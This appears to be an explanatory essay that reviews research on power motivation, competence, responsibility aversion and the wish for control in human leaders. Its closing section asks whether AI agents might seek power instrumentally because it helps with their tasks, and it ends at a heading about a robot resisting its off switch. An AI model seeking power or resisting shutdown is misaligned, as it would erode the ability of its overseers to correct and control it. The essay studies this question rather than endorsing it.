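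The 1-to-10 rating may also have been a poor measure of the desire for power. Workers received a fixed £33 for the group session, while managers received £25 plus a bonus of between £4 and £12 that depended on their team's results. Average pay was the same, but managers' pay was less certain, which may be one reason why risk-takers preferred the role. (Adjusting for managers' appetite for risk made little difference to the gap between the two kinds of team.) The experimenters also encouraged participants to choose the role that best fitted their skills, so some may have answered 10 as much because they thought they would be good at managing as because they wanted to be in charge. Managers also had little power. They could tell two strangers which puzzles to work on for a few minutes, which might not have appealed much to somebody who craves authority. Low ratings are ambiguous too, because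 some people avoid decisions that affect others even if they would make them well, which economists call responsibility aversion.

The result also seems to conflict with Badura and colleagues, who found that people with more motivation to lead generally performed better in leadership roles. Both findings could be right. A student who doesn't want to manage can put up with it for an afternoon, but a reluctant manager who has to do appraisals for ten years may stop trying. Long-term studies of managers' results, including those on n Power, can detect effects like this that a laboratory session would miss. However, people in workplace studies have usually been through some selection already, and if colleagues judge their performance, someone who plainly enjoys leading may get better ratings than their results deserve. Badura and colleagues also found that extraversion, conscientiousness and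 openness, usually considered good traits in a leader, may have harmful effects through motivation to lead.

### Do abler people become leaders?

People who come to lead tend to be somewhat more able than others. In *Intelligence and Leadership*, Judge, Colbert and Ilies (2004) pooled earlier studies and estimated a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership after correcting for measurement error. Correcting for range restriction as well raised the estimate to 0.27. This second correction assumes that intelligence varied only about three quarters as much among the people studied as in the general population, which is plausible if employers had already screened many of them.

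Even at the higher figure, intelligence and leadership would share about 7 per cent of their variance, which leaves plenty of room for exceptions. Someone two standard deviations above average in intelligence would have about a 22 per cent chance of being in the top tenth for leadership, compared with the 14 per cent for dominance. The estimate also combines leader emergence with leader effectiveness, so it isn't purely a measure of who gets chosen.

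Judge and colleagues found that leadership correlated more strongly with intelligence as rated by other people than with intelligence as measured by tests. Observers may notice useful kinds of intelligence that tests miss. But they may also assume that whoever is in charge must be clever, or be impressed by a confident manner and rate the person highly on both intelligence and leadership. If either is true, the studies based on perceived intelligence exaggerate how much ability helps people become leaders, and the test-based figure is the better guide.

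Employers seem to reward ability at least a little. In Bergner's study of 123 business leaders, those with higher cognitive ability earned more and were more likely to have reached the top level, but their supervisors rated their performance only slightly higher. Beyond cognitive ability, personality traits explained another 8 per cent of the variation in leaders' level and another 15 per cent in their performance ratings. Bergner also cites earlier meta-analyses in which cognitive ability was less closely related to success for leaders than for people in other jobs.

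Weidmann and colleagues tested whether good managers get promoted. They found usable LinkedIn profiles for 73 of the people who had managed teams in their experiment. Those who scored one standard deviation higher as managers in the laboratory received 0.16 more promotions a year in their real jobs, a large difference given that the average was 0.25. The same increase in fluid intelligence went with 0.13 more promotions a year, and the same increase in economic decision-making skill went with 0.10 more.

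This is some evidence that organizations promote on merit, but the sample was only 73 people, most of them just a few years into their careers. The definition of a promotion was also rather broad, since it included moving from a low-wage country to a similar job in a high-wage one. Still, the laboratory score measured how well people managed others, and employers had never seen it, so it is harder to argue that the promoted people only seemed more able because they had been promoted.

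Intelligence can also fail to predict how well someone manages. Weidmann and colleagues gave versions of their tests to store managers at a large South American grocery chain, and used the managers' moves between stores to estimate how much each of them added to sales. Among the 94 managers in this analysis, a manager one standard deviation better at economic decision-making scored about 0.19 standard deviations higher on this measure of performance. Fluid intelligence did not predict performance (−0.03), although it had in the laboratory. A chain that promoted its most intelligent employees might therefore miss some of its best managers. This could be expensive. In the published version, Weidmann and colleagues estimate that a manager one standard deviation better raises a store's annual sales by $4.1 million, or 25 per cent.

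### Why does wanting to lead help?

Badura and colleagues found that people with more motivation to lead generally emerged as leaders more often. The obvious explanation is that they apply, while people who don't must wait for somebody else to put them forward. People who want to lead also tend to behave in ways that make them look suitable. In Weidmann and colleagues' experiment, the self-promoted managers managed no better than the lottery managers, but they listed more management skills on LinkedIn, an average of 4.1 compared with 2.4.

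Something similar happens when people meet in person. Anderson and Kilduff (2009), in *Why do dominant personalities attain influence in face-to-face groups?*, found that people rated dominant individuals as more competent even after the analysis accounted for actual ability. In comments quoted in Management Issues' *survival of the loudest*, Anderson said that the most dominant quarter of participants gave answers 63 per cent of the time and the least dominant quarter only 36 per cent, although the two groups were equally competent.

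A group of strangers may have a problem to solve and no record of anyone's past performance. The person who keeps offering answers seems to know the subject, so the others begin to defer to them, while a quieter person who knows just as much shows no sign of it. But dominance and intelligence have a correlation of only about 0.1, so a forceful manner is very weak evidence of ability. Judging ability by manner could also explain why perceived intelligence correlates with leadership more strongly than tested intelligence does.

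According to the "babble hypothesis", how much people talk determines who emerges as leader, regardless of the quality of what they say. MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) confirmed part of this in *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, finding that speaking time still predicted leader emergence after they took account of intelligence, personality and gender. This shows that talkative people's success isn't just a by-product of being clever or extraverted. Quality may still matter, though, since someone might talk a lot because they have a lot of useful things to say.

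People may also talk more because they are already seen as leaders. As Silicon Canals points out, a group may direct its questions to the person it regards as the leader, which gives that person more time to speak. MacLaren and colleagues used a two-stage statistical method to address this. Methods of this kind first predict how much each person will talk from other facts about them, then test whether the predicted amount, rather than the actual amount, is associated with becoming a leader. This removes the group's influence on who talks, but only if those other facts don't affect leadership in some other way, which is difficult to prove.

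*Signaling with babble?*, a later study by Andrew Loignon and colleagues, supports the basic finding. It covered 38 teams, with more than 190 members in total, in a simulated expedition up Mount Everest. On average, members who spoke more looked more like leaders to their teammates. The study also suggests that listeners interpret speaking time differently for men and women, so talking more may not benefit men and women equally.

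People can talk a lot without wanting power. Some talk because they are sociable or nervous, while some who badly want to be in charge say little in meetings and lobby afterwards. An experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Appearances Really Count When Rising to the Top* comes closer to testing motivation itself. Kilduff and a colleague put some participants into an eager, "promotion-focused" state of mind, others into a more cautious one concerned with avoiding losses, and others into a neutral one. Groups then had 20 minutes to rank 13 items, such as employees and industry contacts, by importance to an imaginary start-up. The eager participants gained more status in their groups, and their teammates rated them as more proactive.

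Since the experimenters decided who would be eager, differences in ability are unlikely to explain the differences in standing. This is evidence of causal separability, because changing people's motivation for a few minutes changed their standing without making them more able. But feeling eager about a task is not quite a desire for power, and 20 minutes gives a group little time to discover that its most energetic member has poor judgement.

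Groups with more time may choose differently. Cheng (2013) found that people could win influence in newly formed groups either through dominance, which relies on intimidation, or through prestige, which relies on earning respect for one's skills. *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020) found that people in established groups around the world gave more status both to those who could benefit others and to those who could harm them. However, the ability to do harm predicted little or nothing once the analysis controlled for the ability to provide benefits. People who could do harm seem to have had status mainly because many of them could also be useful.

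The two findings differ partly because people can give way to a bully in a discussion without thinking any better of them. It also makes sense that competence counts for more among people who have known each other for years, since they have seen whose advice works. Many appointments fall between these two cases, but an interview panel that sees a candidate for an hour and reads a page of references is closer to the strangers in the laboratory than to neighbours in a village.

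## Does a strong power motive make someone a better leader?

A strong power motive seems to help some people lead, but how much depends on the job and on the person's self-restraint. In the best-known account, David McClelland argued that good managers combine a strong power motive (n Power) with a low need for affiliation and high activity inhibition, or restraint over their impulses. Psychologists call this combination the leadership motive pattern. It predicted who rose in one large company, but studies of managers' performance have had mixed results.

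Researchers measure this restraint by counting the word "not" in stories people make up about pictures, an idea that came from computer analyses of folk tales. People's counts are fairly stable, correlating at 0.57 between sessions two weeks apart. The count also seems to distinguish two kinds of power-motivated people. McClelland and colleagues found that those with low counts drank more, were ruder, and collected status symbols such as fancy cars. Those with high counts were more likely to win elected office, and the heroes of their stories tended to use power on someone else's behalf.

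### The evidence from managers

In *Power Is the Great Motivator*, McClelland and Burnham (1976) argued to a business audience that a strong power motive makes someone a better manager. They surveyed more than 50 managers in one large American company and judged them by the morale of their subordinates, who rated how clearly the office was organized and how much team spirit it had. Over 70 per cent of the managers scored above the average person on need for power (n Power). The good managers differed most from the others in having a stronger need for power than need to be liked. This was true of 80 per cent of the better sales managers and 10 per cent of the poorer ones. In research, product development and operations, the figures were 73 and 22 per cent.

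McClelland and Burnham's explanation is that managers who want to be liked make exceptions. If one employee asks for time off to look after a sick spouse, such a manager agrees almost without thinking, and everyone else feels unfairly treated. Managers with a strong power motive but little restraint did somewhat better. Their subordinates had more team spirit but were often loyal to the manager personally, so the office often became disorganized when the manager left.

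The differences are very large, but the groups were small. If there were ten poorer sales managers, for example, 10 per cent would be one person. Morale is also not the same as results. McClelland and Burnham tried to connect the two by showing that sales districts with higher morale in April 1973 had larger sales gains that year. But the year's gains included the months before April, so good sales that winter may have raised morale.

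The study that followed managers at AT&T, the American telephone company, was stronger because it measured their motives long before it measured their success. McClelland and Richard Boyatzis reported in 1982 that managers who had shown the leadership motive pattern in their early stories tended to rise higher. Kostanić (2025), reviewing this research in *Kad je više manje?*, notes that the pattern still predicted advancement 16 years after the test. A strong achievement motive was associated with success only at the lower levels of management, where promotion depends more on a person's own work. Among technical managers with engineering responsibilities, motives didn't predict promotion.

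The long gap makes it unlikely that success produced the motive. But the study measured success by promotion, which is closer to leader emergence than to leader effectiveness. People who enjoy having an impact may get promoted because they manage well, or because they impress the people who decide on promotions.

Cornelius and Lane (1984), in *The power motive and managerial success in a professionally oriented service industry*, tested all 21 centre managers and 18 curriculum directors at a company that taught second languages to full-time students. Managers with the leadership motive pattern tended to work at the more important centres, but the pattern was not related to their administrative performance, as measured from company records, or to their subordinates' morale. Among the first-line supervisors, a need for affiliation went with better performance and more favourable attitudes among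 subordinates, the opposite of what McClelland would have predicted.

The motive seems to have helped people get good positions without helping them do the job, but the study was too small to rule out a modest benefit. If the pattern really correlated with performance at 0.3, a study of 21 managers would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time. Cornelius and Lane suggest that wanting to influence others may matter less in technical and professional work. That fits the engineers at AT&T, though the explanation is after the fact. A teacher who knows how to run a class may not need a manager who enjoys influencing people, and may just want a pleasant one.

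Other studies also cast doubt on the idea that good managers have a low need for affiliation. Steinmann and colleagues studied 70 managers in 2015 and found that the most successful combined strong needs for power and affiliation with high restraint. This conflicts less with McClelland and Burnham's data than it seems to, because their percentages were for managers whose need for power was *stronger* than their need to be liked, and a manager can be high in both and still meet that condition. Warmth may do no harm if the manager can still refuse a request.

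The relationship may also be curved. Kostanić compared the motives of 201 managers with ratings from 661 of their subordinates. Subordinates gave the best ratings for effectiveness and decision quality to managers with a moderate affiliation motive. The managers' power motive also had a curved relationship with their rated effectiveness and with subordinates' job satisfaction. Studies that test only for a linear relationship could easily get different results depending on whether their managers were mostly high or low in the power motive. Kostanić adds that researchers have measured both motives and success in different ways, so some of the contradictions between studies may not be real.

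### What can presidents' speeches show?

Psychologists can rarely get presidents to write stories for them to score, so they have scored inaugural addresses instead. According to Time, Richard Donley and David Winter scored twelve presidents, from Theodore Roosevelt to Richard Nixon. Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy had the most power imagery, each with 8.3 images per thousand words. Harry Truman had 7.3 and Lyndon Johnson 6.8. Franklin D. Roosevelt, whom historians usually rank among the greatest presidents, had only 6.3.

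Presidents with more power imagery have generally received higher ratings from historians. *What Does Trump Really Want?*, which scored Donald Trump's 2017 address very high on power, notes this link but adds that power motivation is also associated with polarization. Winning elections depended on how well a president's motives matched those of American society at the time, not on power imagery as such. This is almost the reverse of the pattern at the language company, where the power motive was associated with getting an important post but not with doing the job well.

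House, Spangler and Woycke (1990) found that motives and charisma together accounted for 37 per cent of the variation in presidents' overall performance. This combined figure doesn't show how much power motivation contributed. Some of it could also be due to chance, because there have been so few presidents. With 30 presidents and five predictors unrelated to performance, a standard analysis would appear to explain about 17 per cent of the variation on average.

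It is also unclear whose motives a speech reveals. Jon Favreau wrote most of Barack Obama's major speeches. Winter (2011), in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, replies that Obama presumably chose Favreau for his ability to put Obama's thoughts into words. The two met for an hour about the inaugural address, and the draft went back and forth four or five times. This is a reasonable argument that the general tone of a speech reflects the speaker, but it is less convincing for small differences in score. The gap between the two Roosevelts, for example, comes to three images in a speech of 1,500 words.

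The situation also affects the score. *War Motives*, a set of slides on the same kind of scoring, compares power imagery minus affiliation imagery in messages between governments early and late in two crises. The score rose from −8.33 to 3.33 in British and German messages in July 1914, and fell from 10.67 to −10.50 in American and Soviet messages during the Cuban missile crisis. The leaders' personalities can't have changed that much in a few weeks.

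Presidents' speeches are decent evidence that power imagery and a reputation for greatness go together, but poor evidence that wanting power makes a president better at the job. A president who takes office in a dangerous period may talk more about power, and may later get credit for dealing with the danger, whatever his motives were. Historians may also call a president great partly because he had a large impact, and the power motive is a desire for impact.

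### How restraint changes what the motive does

The persuasion task mentioned earlier suggests how the motive might help. In *Inhibited Power Motivation and Persuasive Communication*, Schultheiss and Brunstein (2002) gave 68 German students and workers the picture-story exercise and scored the stories for n Power and restraint. They then told the participants to argue their own view on animal experiments as persuasively as possible to someone who would argue back.

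Before the discussion, all participants listened to a relaxation tape. For a randomly chosen half, the tape went on to describe the discussion, and they imagined an opponent who disagreed at first and slowly became uncertain. Schultheiss and Brunstein expected this exercise to matter because verbal instructions alone usually don't arouse implicit motives. The actual opponent worked for the experimenters and sat quietly with a neutral expression. Participants spoke for about two minutes on average, and four observers later rated the videos.

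Schultheiss and Brunstein's regression coefficients give the following predictions for people who had imagined the discussion. "High" and "low" mean one standard deviation above and below average, and the persuasiveness ratings are in standard deviations from the average.

| | High restraint | Low restraint |
|---|---|---|
| High n Power | 0.96 | −0.66 |
| Low n Power | −0.90 | 0.56 |

Power-motivated people were the most persuasive if they were also restrained, and well below average if they weren't. Among those who had only relaxed, neither trait made much difference, and predicted persuasiveness ranged from −0.28 to 0.40. Across all 68 people, the correlation between n Power and persuasiveness was −0.01, so a researcher who had measured only those two things would have concluded that the motive was irrelevant.

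The restrained, power-motivated speakers spoke more fluently, gestured more and raised their eyebrows more often, and the difference in ratings disappeared once Schultheiss and Brunstein controlled for these three behaviours. These speakers did not present more or better arguments, and observers did not find them more dominant or less friendly than other people. Someone with a strong desire to have an impact may therefore not look power-hungry.

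The low-restraint, low-power group is harder to explain. If a power motive supplies the energy and restraint directs it, people with little of either should have been unimpressive, but they came second. Schultheiss and Brunstein hadn't predicted this. They suggest that imagining success gave even this group some motivation, which they had little restraint to hold back, but they also say the result may be due to chance. Only 34 people imagined the discussion, so the study had very few of each type, and the cells of the table are the model's predictions for them.

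The study also measured how persuasive speakers seemed, not whether they changed anyone's mind. The opponent wasn't free to change his, so nobody knows whether the highly rated speakers would have convinced anyone. The study randomly assigned who imagined the discussion, but not who had a strong power motive or a lot of restraint, so people with both might differ from others in other ways, such as having had more practice at public speaking.

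### Motive and skill in the same person

The most plausible interpretation of this evidence is that the power motive affects how much effort people put into influencing others, and restraint affects what form that effort takes. Schultheiss and Brunstein cite a 1961 study in which power-motivated students were more likely to get good grades in courses that encouraged participation. Presumably they were no cleverer in these courses, but tried harder because they had a chance to impress the other students. Over the years, such effort should also give people more practice and so more skill, though none of these studies measured practice directly.

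McClelland and Burnham's own cases show that the motive isn't enough, and perhaps not always necessary. A sales manager they call George Prentice had the motives they recommend, but he managed people by threatening them, and his colleagues called him a monster who would "walk over his grandmother". At a workshop he recognized that this was counterproductive, and he began to coach people instead of giving orders. His company promoted him to vice president shortly afterwards, and he did even better in that job. McClelland and Burnham attribute the improvement to his realizing that he needed to be less coercive.

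Charlie Blake had the wrong motives. His need for power was low, his need for affiliation was above average, and morale in his sales office was very poor. After the workshop, he set realistic goals with his salespeople, promised to back them up and stopped trying to do all the selling himself. Six months later, his scores for team spirit and some other areas where he had been low had risen from around the 30th percentile to the 55th.

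McClelland and Burnham say that Blake's power motivation had risen, but their evidence is that he managed differently. A simpler explanation is that he learned how to manage. Part of the improvement may also have been luck, since offices with very low scores tend to do better the next time even if nothing has changed. Still, if Blake could learn to behave like a power-motivated manager without becoming one, motive and skill are at least partly separable.

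Blake's case also shows how hard it is to generalize from people who are already managers. Ken Briggs, another of McClelland and Burnham's managers, was around the 15th percentile for n Power and above the 90th for achievement. He had been an excellent salesman, which probably helped him get promoted, but he ran a chaotic office because he tried to do most things himself. If companies promote some people because they like influencing others and some because they sell a lot, many managers with low n Power will be like Briggs. They may manage badly because they are used to working alone, not because they lack a desire for power. Quiet people who would have run an office well, but never sold much or asked for promotion, aren't in the sample.

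These studies therefore provide much stronger evidence on whether the motive helps people once they are managers than on whether able people tend to have it. Answering the second question would require testing both n Power and ability in people who hadn't been through any selection. The experiment in which eager volunteers managed no better than people chosen by lottery doesn't answer it, because it relied on people's reports of how much they wanted the job, which are a very poor measure of n Power. But a similar experiment would work well if researchers had participants write picture stories beforehand, chose all the managers by lottery, and checked whether those with high n Power and high restraint got more out of their teams.

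## Why do some people avoid taking charge while others pay for it?

Many people who could decide well for a group prefer not to, largely because they feel less sure of themselves when a decision will affect others. Other people give up money to stay in charge. Most seem to do so because they dislike interference in their own affairs, while a minority enjoy deciding what happens to other people.

Responsibility aversion means being less willing to make a decision when it affects other people. Someone who leaves every decision to others, even those that affect only themselves, isn't responsibility-averse in this sense.

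### Leaving the decision to a vote

Edelson, Polania and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Computational and neurobiological foundations of leadership decisions*, using small groups who played a series of gambles. KQED's *What makes a leader* explains the procedure. For each gamble, a player could decide alone whether to take it or could leave the decision to a majority vote. In "self" trials the result changed only that player's winnings, and in "group" trials it changed everyone's.

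People left more decisions to the vote in trials where the outcome affected the whole group. According to ZNZ News' *Lead or follow*, almost all of them needed more certainty to decide for others than for themselves. The size of this difference varied, and people who showed little difference tended to score higher on leadership questionnaires. They had also generally held more senior positions, for example in the Swiss military or the Scouts.

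Comparing each person with themselves is the main strength of this design. Someone may prefer a vote because they find gambles confusing or think a group decides better than one person. Those reasons apply in self trials too, so they can't explain why the same person defers more in group trials.

Edelson and colleagues tested several possible explanations for responsibility aversion, the reluctance to decide for others. People might become more cautious about risk, more worried about losses, or less willing to accept ambiguity (unknown odds) when others stand to lose. None of these preferences explained the aversion. The University of Zurich's *Lead or Follow* reports that a liking for being in control didn't explain it either. So people who readily decide for others are not simply the ones who enjoy control.

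It isn't clear whether people lead because they are less averse to responsibility or become less averse to it by leading. The neuroscientist Tali Sharot raised the second possibility with NPR. The study's brain scans can't show which came first. They link differences in responsibility aversion to the flow of information between brain regions, but years of giving orders could change that flow too.

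ZNZ News reports that participants in the study with particularly low responsibility aversion were more willing to decide for their groups, but did not win them more money than participants who preferred to decide together. Similarly, the eager volunteers got no more out of their teams than managers picked by lottery.

### How a threshold produces responsibility aversion

Edelson and colleagues propose that people demand more certainty about the best choice when others will share the outcome. In a simple model of this, a player compares two options and estimates the difference in their value, v. The player decides alone if v exceeds a threshold, t, in either direction, and otherwise defers. Responsibility for others raises t.

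Suppose the value differences follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance of deferring is then

P(defer) = 2Φ(t) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the share of the curve that lies below t. The players in this table are invented.

| Player | Threshold, self | Threshold, group | Defers, self | Defers, group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
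| Typical player | 0.5 | 0.8 | 38.3% | 57.6% | 19.3 points |
| Authoritarian leader | 0.3 | 0.3 | 23.6% | 23.6% | 0 |
| Egalitarian leader | 1.2 | 1.2 | 77.0% | 77.0% | 0 |
| Habitual deferrer | 1.5 | 1.8 | 86.6% | 92.8% | 6.2 points |

The typical player defers about 19 percentage points more often in group trials but is no worse at judging gambles. If the experimenters removed the option to defer to a vote, this player would choose equally well in both kinds of trial.

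The two leaders have no responsibility aversion, although one decides most things alone and the other usually asks the group. Edelson gives this as an advantage of the theory, since real leaders include both types. Counting how often someone takes charge is therefore a poor way to measure responsibility aversion. Changes in how often someone defers can also mislead. The habitual deferrer's threshold rises by the same 0.3 as the typical player's, but the deferral rate can't rise much because it is already so high.

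Counting how often people take charge also mixes willingness with skill. A player with typical thresholds who saw the differences between gambles more clearly, so that they seemed 25 per cent larger, would defer in 31 per cent of self trials and 48 per cent of group trials. Greater skill makes this player take charge more often in both conditions, but the gap between them is 17 points, close to the typical player's 19. Comparing the two conditions therefore removes most of the effect of skill.

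### Higher standards or lower confidence?

The same deferrals would occur if the typical player's threshold stayed at 0.5 but every difference felt only 62.5 per cent as large in group trials. A true difference of 0.8 would then feel like 0.5, so the player would again defer 57.6 per cent of the time. We therefore can't tell from deferral rates alone whether responsibility makes people demand more certainty before deciding or makes them feel less certain.

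*Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (Bao, Edelson and Hare, 2026) therefore measured confidence directly, in a task without gambling. Groups of four strangers first introduced themselves and played two team games. Each person then sat in a cubicle to do the task. On each trial, they saw two circles for 0.7 seconds, one with 50 dots and the other with 52 to 74, and said which had more. They also rated their confidence from 50 to 100 per cent, under a payment rule that made honest ratings the most profitable. In half the trials, a correct answer earned money only for the participant. In the other half, it earned the same amount for all four members of the group.

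People were equally accurate when they played for themselves and for the group, but they were less confident when the group's money was at stake. The difference remained even when they had unlimited time to look at the dots. Another 108 people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and saw a summary of their accuracy after every ten trials. This feedback brought their confidence in line with their accuracy when they played for themselves, but they remained underconfident when they played for the group.

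A group trial is also worth four times as many points in total, so the larger sum might have unsettled people. Bao and colleagues tested this by having people play only for themselves, with either 15 or 60 points at stake. The larger stake made them slower but not less confident.

In a further task, 117 of the participants could hand the decision to a panel of experts that was right either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. People handed more decisions to the 90 per cent experts when playing for the group, and the fall in confidence was enough to explain the increase. There was no clear difference with the 70 per cent experts, which makes sense because people were usually more than 70 per cent sure of their answers on the easier trials.

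Bao and colleagues estimate a small increase, with a coefficient of 0.12. If that is on the log-odds scale, as is usual for yes-or-no choices, it would raise someone's rate of delegation from 50 to 53 per cent. Still, the result helps with a problem in the 2018 experiment, where people deferred to group members whose money was at stake, perhaps because they felt those members deserved a say. The experts had no stake, so that sense of fairness can't explain why people turned to them.

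The 2026 study supports the main finding of the 2018 study, but two of its three authors also worked on the earlier one, and both studies took place in Zurich. A replication by a different laboratory would be more convincing.

Even so, this is fairly good evidence that people's willingness to decide can change without their competence changing. When the experimenters changed who would be affected by a decision, people's willingness to make it changed, but their accuracy stayed the same.

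### Blame, regret and concern for others

Bao and colleagues' experiment does not show why confidence falls, but fear of blame may be one reason. Participants knew that the experimenters would announce their results for the group trials in front of the group. In the delegation task, the experimenters announced results only for trials that participants had decided themselves, so handing a decision to the experts also kept a possible mistake private.

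Blame seems to matter, but it doesn't fully explain why people avoid taking charge. Northeastern University's *New research explores why people ‘pass the buck’* describes experiments by Mary Steffel and colleagues in which people could choose a reservation themselves or pass the choice to someone else. They were more likely to pass it on when the reservation was for their boss than when it was for themselves, even if the boss would never know who had made it. They also passed decisions only to people with the authority to take responsibility for them, which suggests they weren't just avoiding the effort of deciding.

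Deciding as a group may also make bad results easier to bear. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, participants chose on each trial whether to play a lottery alone or join a group that decided by majority vote. The worse their experiences had been, the more likely they were to join. A bad result made their next choice worse if they had played alone, but not if they had been part of a majority.

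Concern for others may also play a part. In Bao and colleagues' study, people who felt closer to their group lost more confidence when deciding for it, with correlations between −0.15 and −0.30 in three versions of the task. The weakest correlation could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, some people turn down responsibility because they care about the people affected, rather than because they have no interest in power.

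### Paying to keep control

Bao and colleagues' participants also kept control too often. They delegated more when playing for the group, but in both conditions they tended to decide for themselves when the experts were more likely to be right, and they earned less as a result. Their loss of confidence in group trials may therefore have helped their groups slightly.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports the best-known experiment on this reluctance to give up control, with 504 participants, mostly students. In its main game, a principal and an agent had to pick one of 36 cards. One card was face up and paid each of them 10 points. Of the face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points, another paid the agent 40, and the other 33 paid nothing.

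The principal began with the authority to choose a card but could hand it to the agent. Both players could then spend points on a chance to learn where the good cards were. A probability E of learning this cost 25E² points, so a 50 per cent chance cost 6.25. The player without authority then recommended a card, and the player with authority made the choice.

In two of the four versions, the agent's favourite card also earned the principal 35 points. Delegating made sense in these versions because the agent would search harder and the principal would lose little if the agent chose selfishly. In the version that favoured delegation most, a principal could expect 25.6 points by delegating and 23.3, about 9 per cent less, by keeping authority, if both players tried to earn as much as they could.

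Principals delegated in only about 40 per cent of the cases where it would have been profitable. By their own estimates of how hard agents would search, delegating was profitable in the clear majority of cases, so being too pessimistic about the agents doesn't explain why they didn't delegate more.

Principals seem to have disliked having the agent overrule them. A principal who delegated got 35 points from the agent's favourite card whether or not the principal's own search had succeeded. But principals who had found their own best card, and then watched the agent choose another, were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had found nothing. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people keep authority partly to avoid regretting that they gave it away.

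Authority also changed how hard people worked. Those who had it searched more than was profitable, while between 30 and 50 per cent of subordinates made no effort, although a little effort cost almost nothing. Comparing results would therefore make some people without authority look less able than they are.

### Control over oneself or power over others?

In Fehr and colleagues' game, the player with authority determined both players' earnings. A principal might have kept authority to have power over the agent, or just to stop the agent from having power over the principal.

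Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a way to measure how much people value a decision right beyond what it helps them earn. A large majority of their participants placed some extra value on it. But Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) note in *Preferences for Power* that this method, as its inventors acknowledge, can't distinguish a desire to affect someone else's payoff from a dislike of being affected by someone else's decision.

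Pikulina and Tergiman make a similar point about a 2014 experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler. Participants could bet on their own performance in a quiz or on their partner's, and they preferred to bet on themselves. They may have liked controlling their own earnings or disliked depending on somebody else, and neither motive requires a wish for power over the partner.

To isolate power over others, Pikulina and Tergiman designed a game in which no one else could affect the decision-maker's own payoff. Player A could accept $12.30 each for A and B, or pay a price to choose any payoff for B from nothing to $16.30. The price varied by round from −$0.25 to $2. At −$0.25, A earned 25 cents more by choosing for B, so a player who disliked deciding for others could give up that money to avoid it.

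A player might pay because they want B to have a particular amount, so the game had a second part. Suppose A paid $1 in the first part and gave B $9, which left A with $11.30. In the second part, A chose between that same result and $12.30 for each player. A player who wanted B to get $9 should give up the dollar again, but one who had enjoyed choosing B's payoff should take the $12.30, because paying no longer buys any extra power.

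About 28 per cent of participants behaved in this second way. They gave up more than 10 per cent of their potential payoff to choose B's earnings but paid nothing to bring about the same result when they couldn't choose. Another 8 per cent or so valued both power and the result. About 47 per cent paid in neither part.

Confused players might also pay in the first part but not the second, and so appear to value power. But confusion should be equally common when B is a charity, and very few people paid in this pattern when Pikulina and Tergiman ran that version. Hardly any did when A could only pay to have a computer pick B's payoff at random. Participants seem to have wanted to decide another person's outcome themselves, not just to affect it.

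The 28 per cent gave amounts across almost the whole range from $0 to $16.30, so they weren't consistently kind or cruel. By contrast, 93.8 per cent of the people who cared about the result always gave B the maximum. Pikulina and Tergiman conclude that people who value power could do considerable harm in top positions. That is a large extrapolation from a game in which nobody could lose more than a few dollars. They also assume that such people are more likely to seek and reach positions of authority, which the game didn't test.

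The finding extends beyond one group of participants. *Who Wants Power* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz) used a different method and sampled the general population in six countries. It found that people valued influence over others' outcomes for its own sake, though some much more than others.

In *Decision Rights*, Neri and Rommeswinkel concluded instead that most of their participants valued decision rights because they disliked interference, not because they enjoyed freedom of choice or power over others. The two findings are largely compatible, since a dislike of interference can be the main motive for most people while more than a quarter also enjoy power. Pikulina and Tergiman add that Neri and Rommeswinkel's participants could affect others' payoffs only probabilistically, and their own participants didn't pay for that kind of power either. Overall, the results fit Lammers and colleagues'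 finding that people who want power are mostly satisfied by autonomy.

### The same choice for different reasons

A single decision to keep or give up control therefore reveals little about motive. In a simplified version of Bao and colleagues' model, a person keeps a decision if

c + k > d,

where c is the person's confidence in their own answer, d is their confidence in the other decision-maker, and k is the value they place on being the one who decides. A negative k means that they would be relieved to hand it over. Suppose four people can each consult an expert who is right 90 per cent of the time, so d is 90.

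| Person | Confidence in own answer (c) | Value of deciding (k) | c + k | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 92 | 0 | 92 | Keeps the decision |
| Ben | 80 | 12 | 92 | Keeps the decision |
| Carla | 80 | 0 | 80 | Hands it over |
| David | 92 | −8 | 84 | Hands it over |

Anna and Ben both take charge, but Anna does so because she expects to be right and Ben because he likes to decide. If their confidence is accurate, Ben's choice lowers the chance of a correct answer by 10 points. Carla hands the decision over because she is cautious, and David does it despite being better than the expert. An observer who saw only their choices would group Anna with Ben and Carla with David. (The same problem arises with an AI agent that hands a decision back to its user.)

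Asking people how confident they are separates Anna from Ben and Carla from David, but it doesn't explain Ben's 12 or David's −8. Ben may want power over the people affected, or he may just resent having an expert decide for him. If he would also pay to set a stranger's earnings when nobody can interfere with his own, he probably wants power. David may fear blame or have no interest in being in charge. If he keeps the decision once he knows nobody will find out who made it, he probably feared blame.

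## Should AI agents be expected to show the same separation?

The evidence from people is only a weak reason to expect power-seeking to be separable from competence in AI agents. People seek power partly because they enjoy it, and many competent people don't enjoy it. An AI agent might seek power without enjoying anything, simply because power helps with its task. That depends on how useful power is, what the drawbacks of seeking it are, and what training has rewarded. Researchers disagree about all three.

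### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador made the best-known case for separation in their 2019 Scientific American article. They argue that people associate intelligence with dominance because intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise socially and reproduce. But intelligence is only the ability to use knowledge to pursue a goal, and the goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals, it came from natural selection. AI systems didn't evolve, so LeCun and Zador expect them to have no survival instinct and to serve whatever goals people set.

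The best evidence offered for the separation is about animals. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males fight because only the strongest get to mate. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, though males sometimes fight over them. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain the difference. But dominance seems to have evolved where it brought a benefit, and an AI agent that can plan might work out for itself that dominance would benefit it.

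### Why would a coffee robot resist its off switch?

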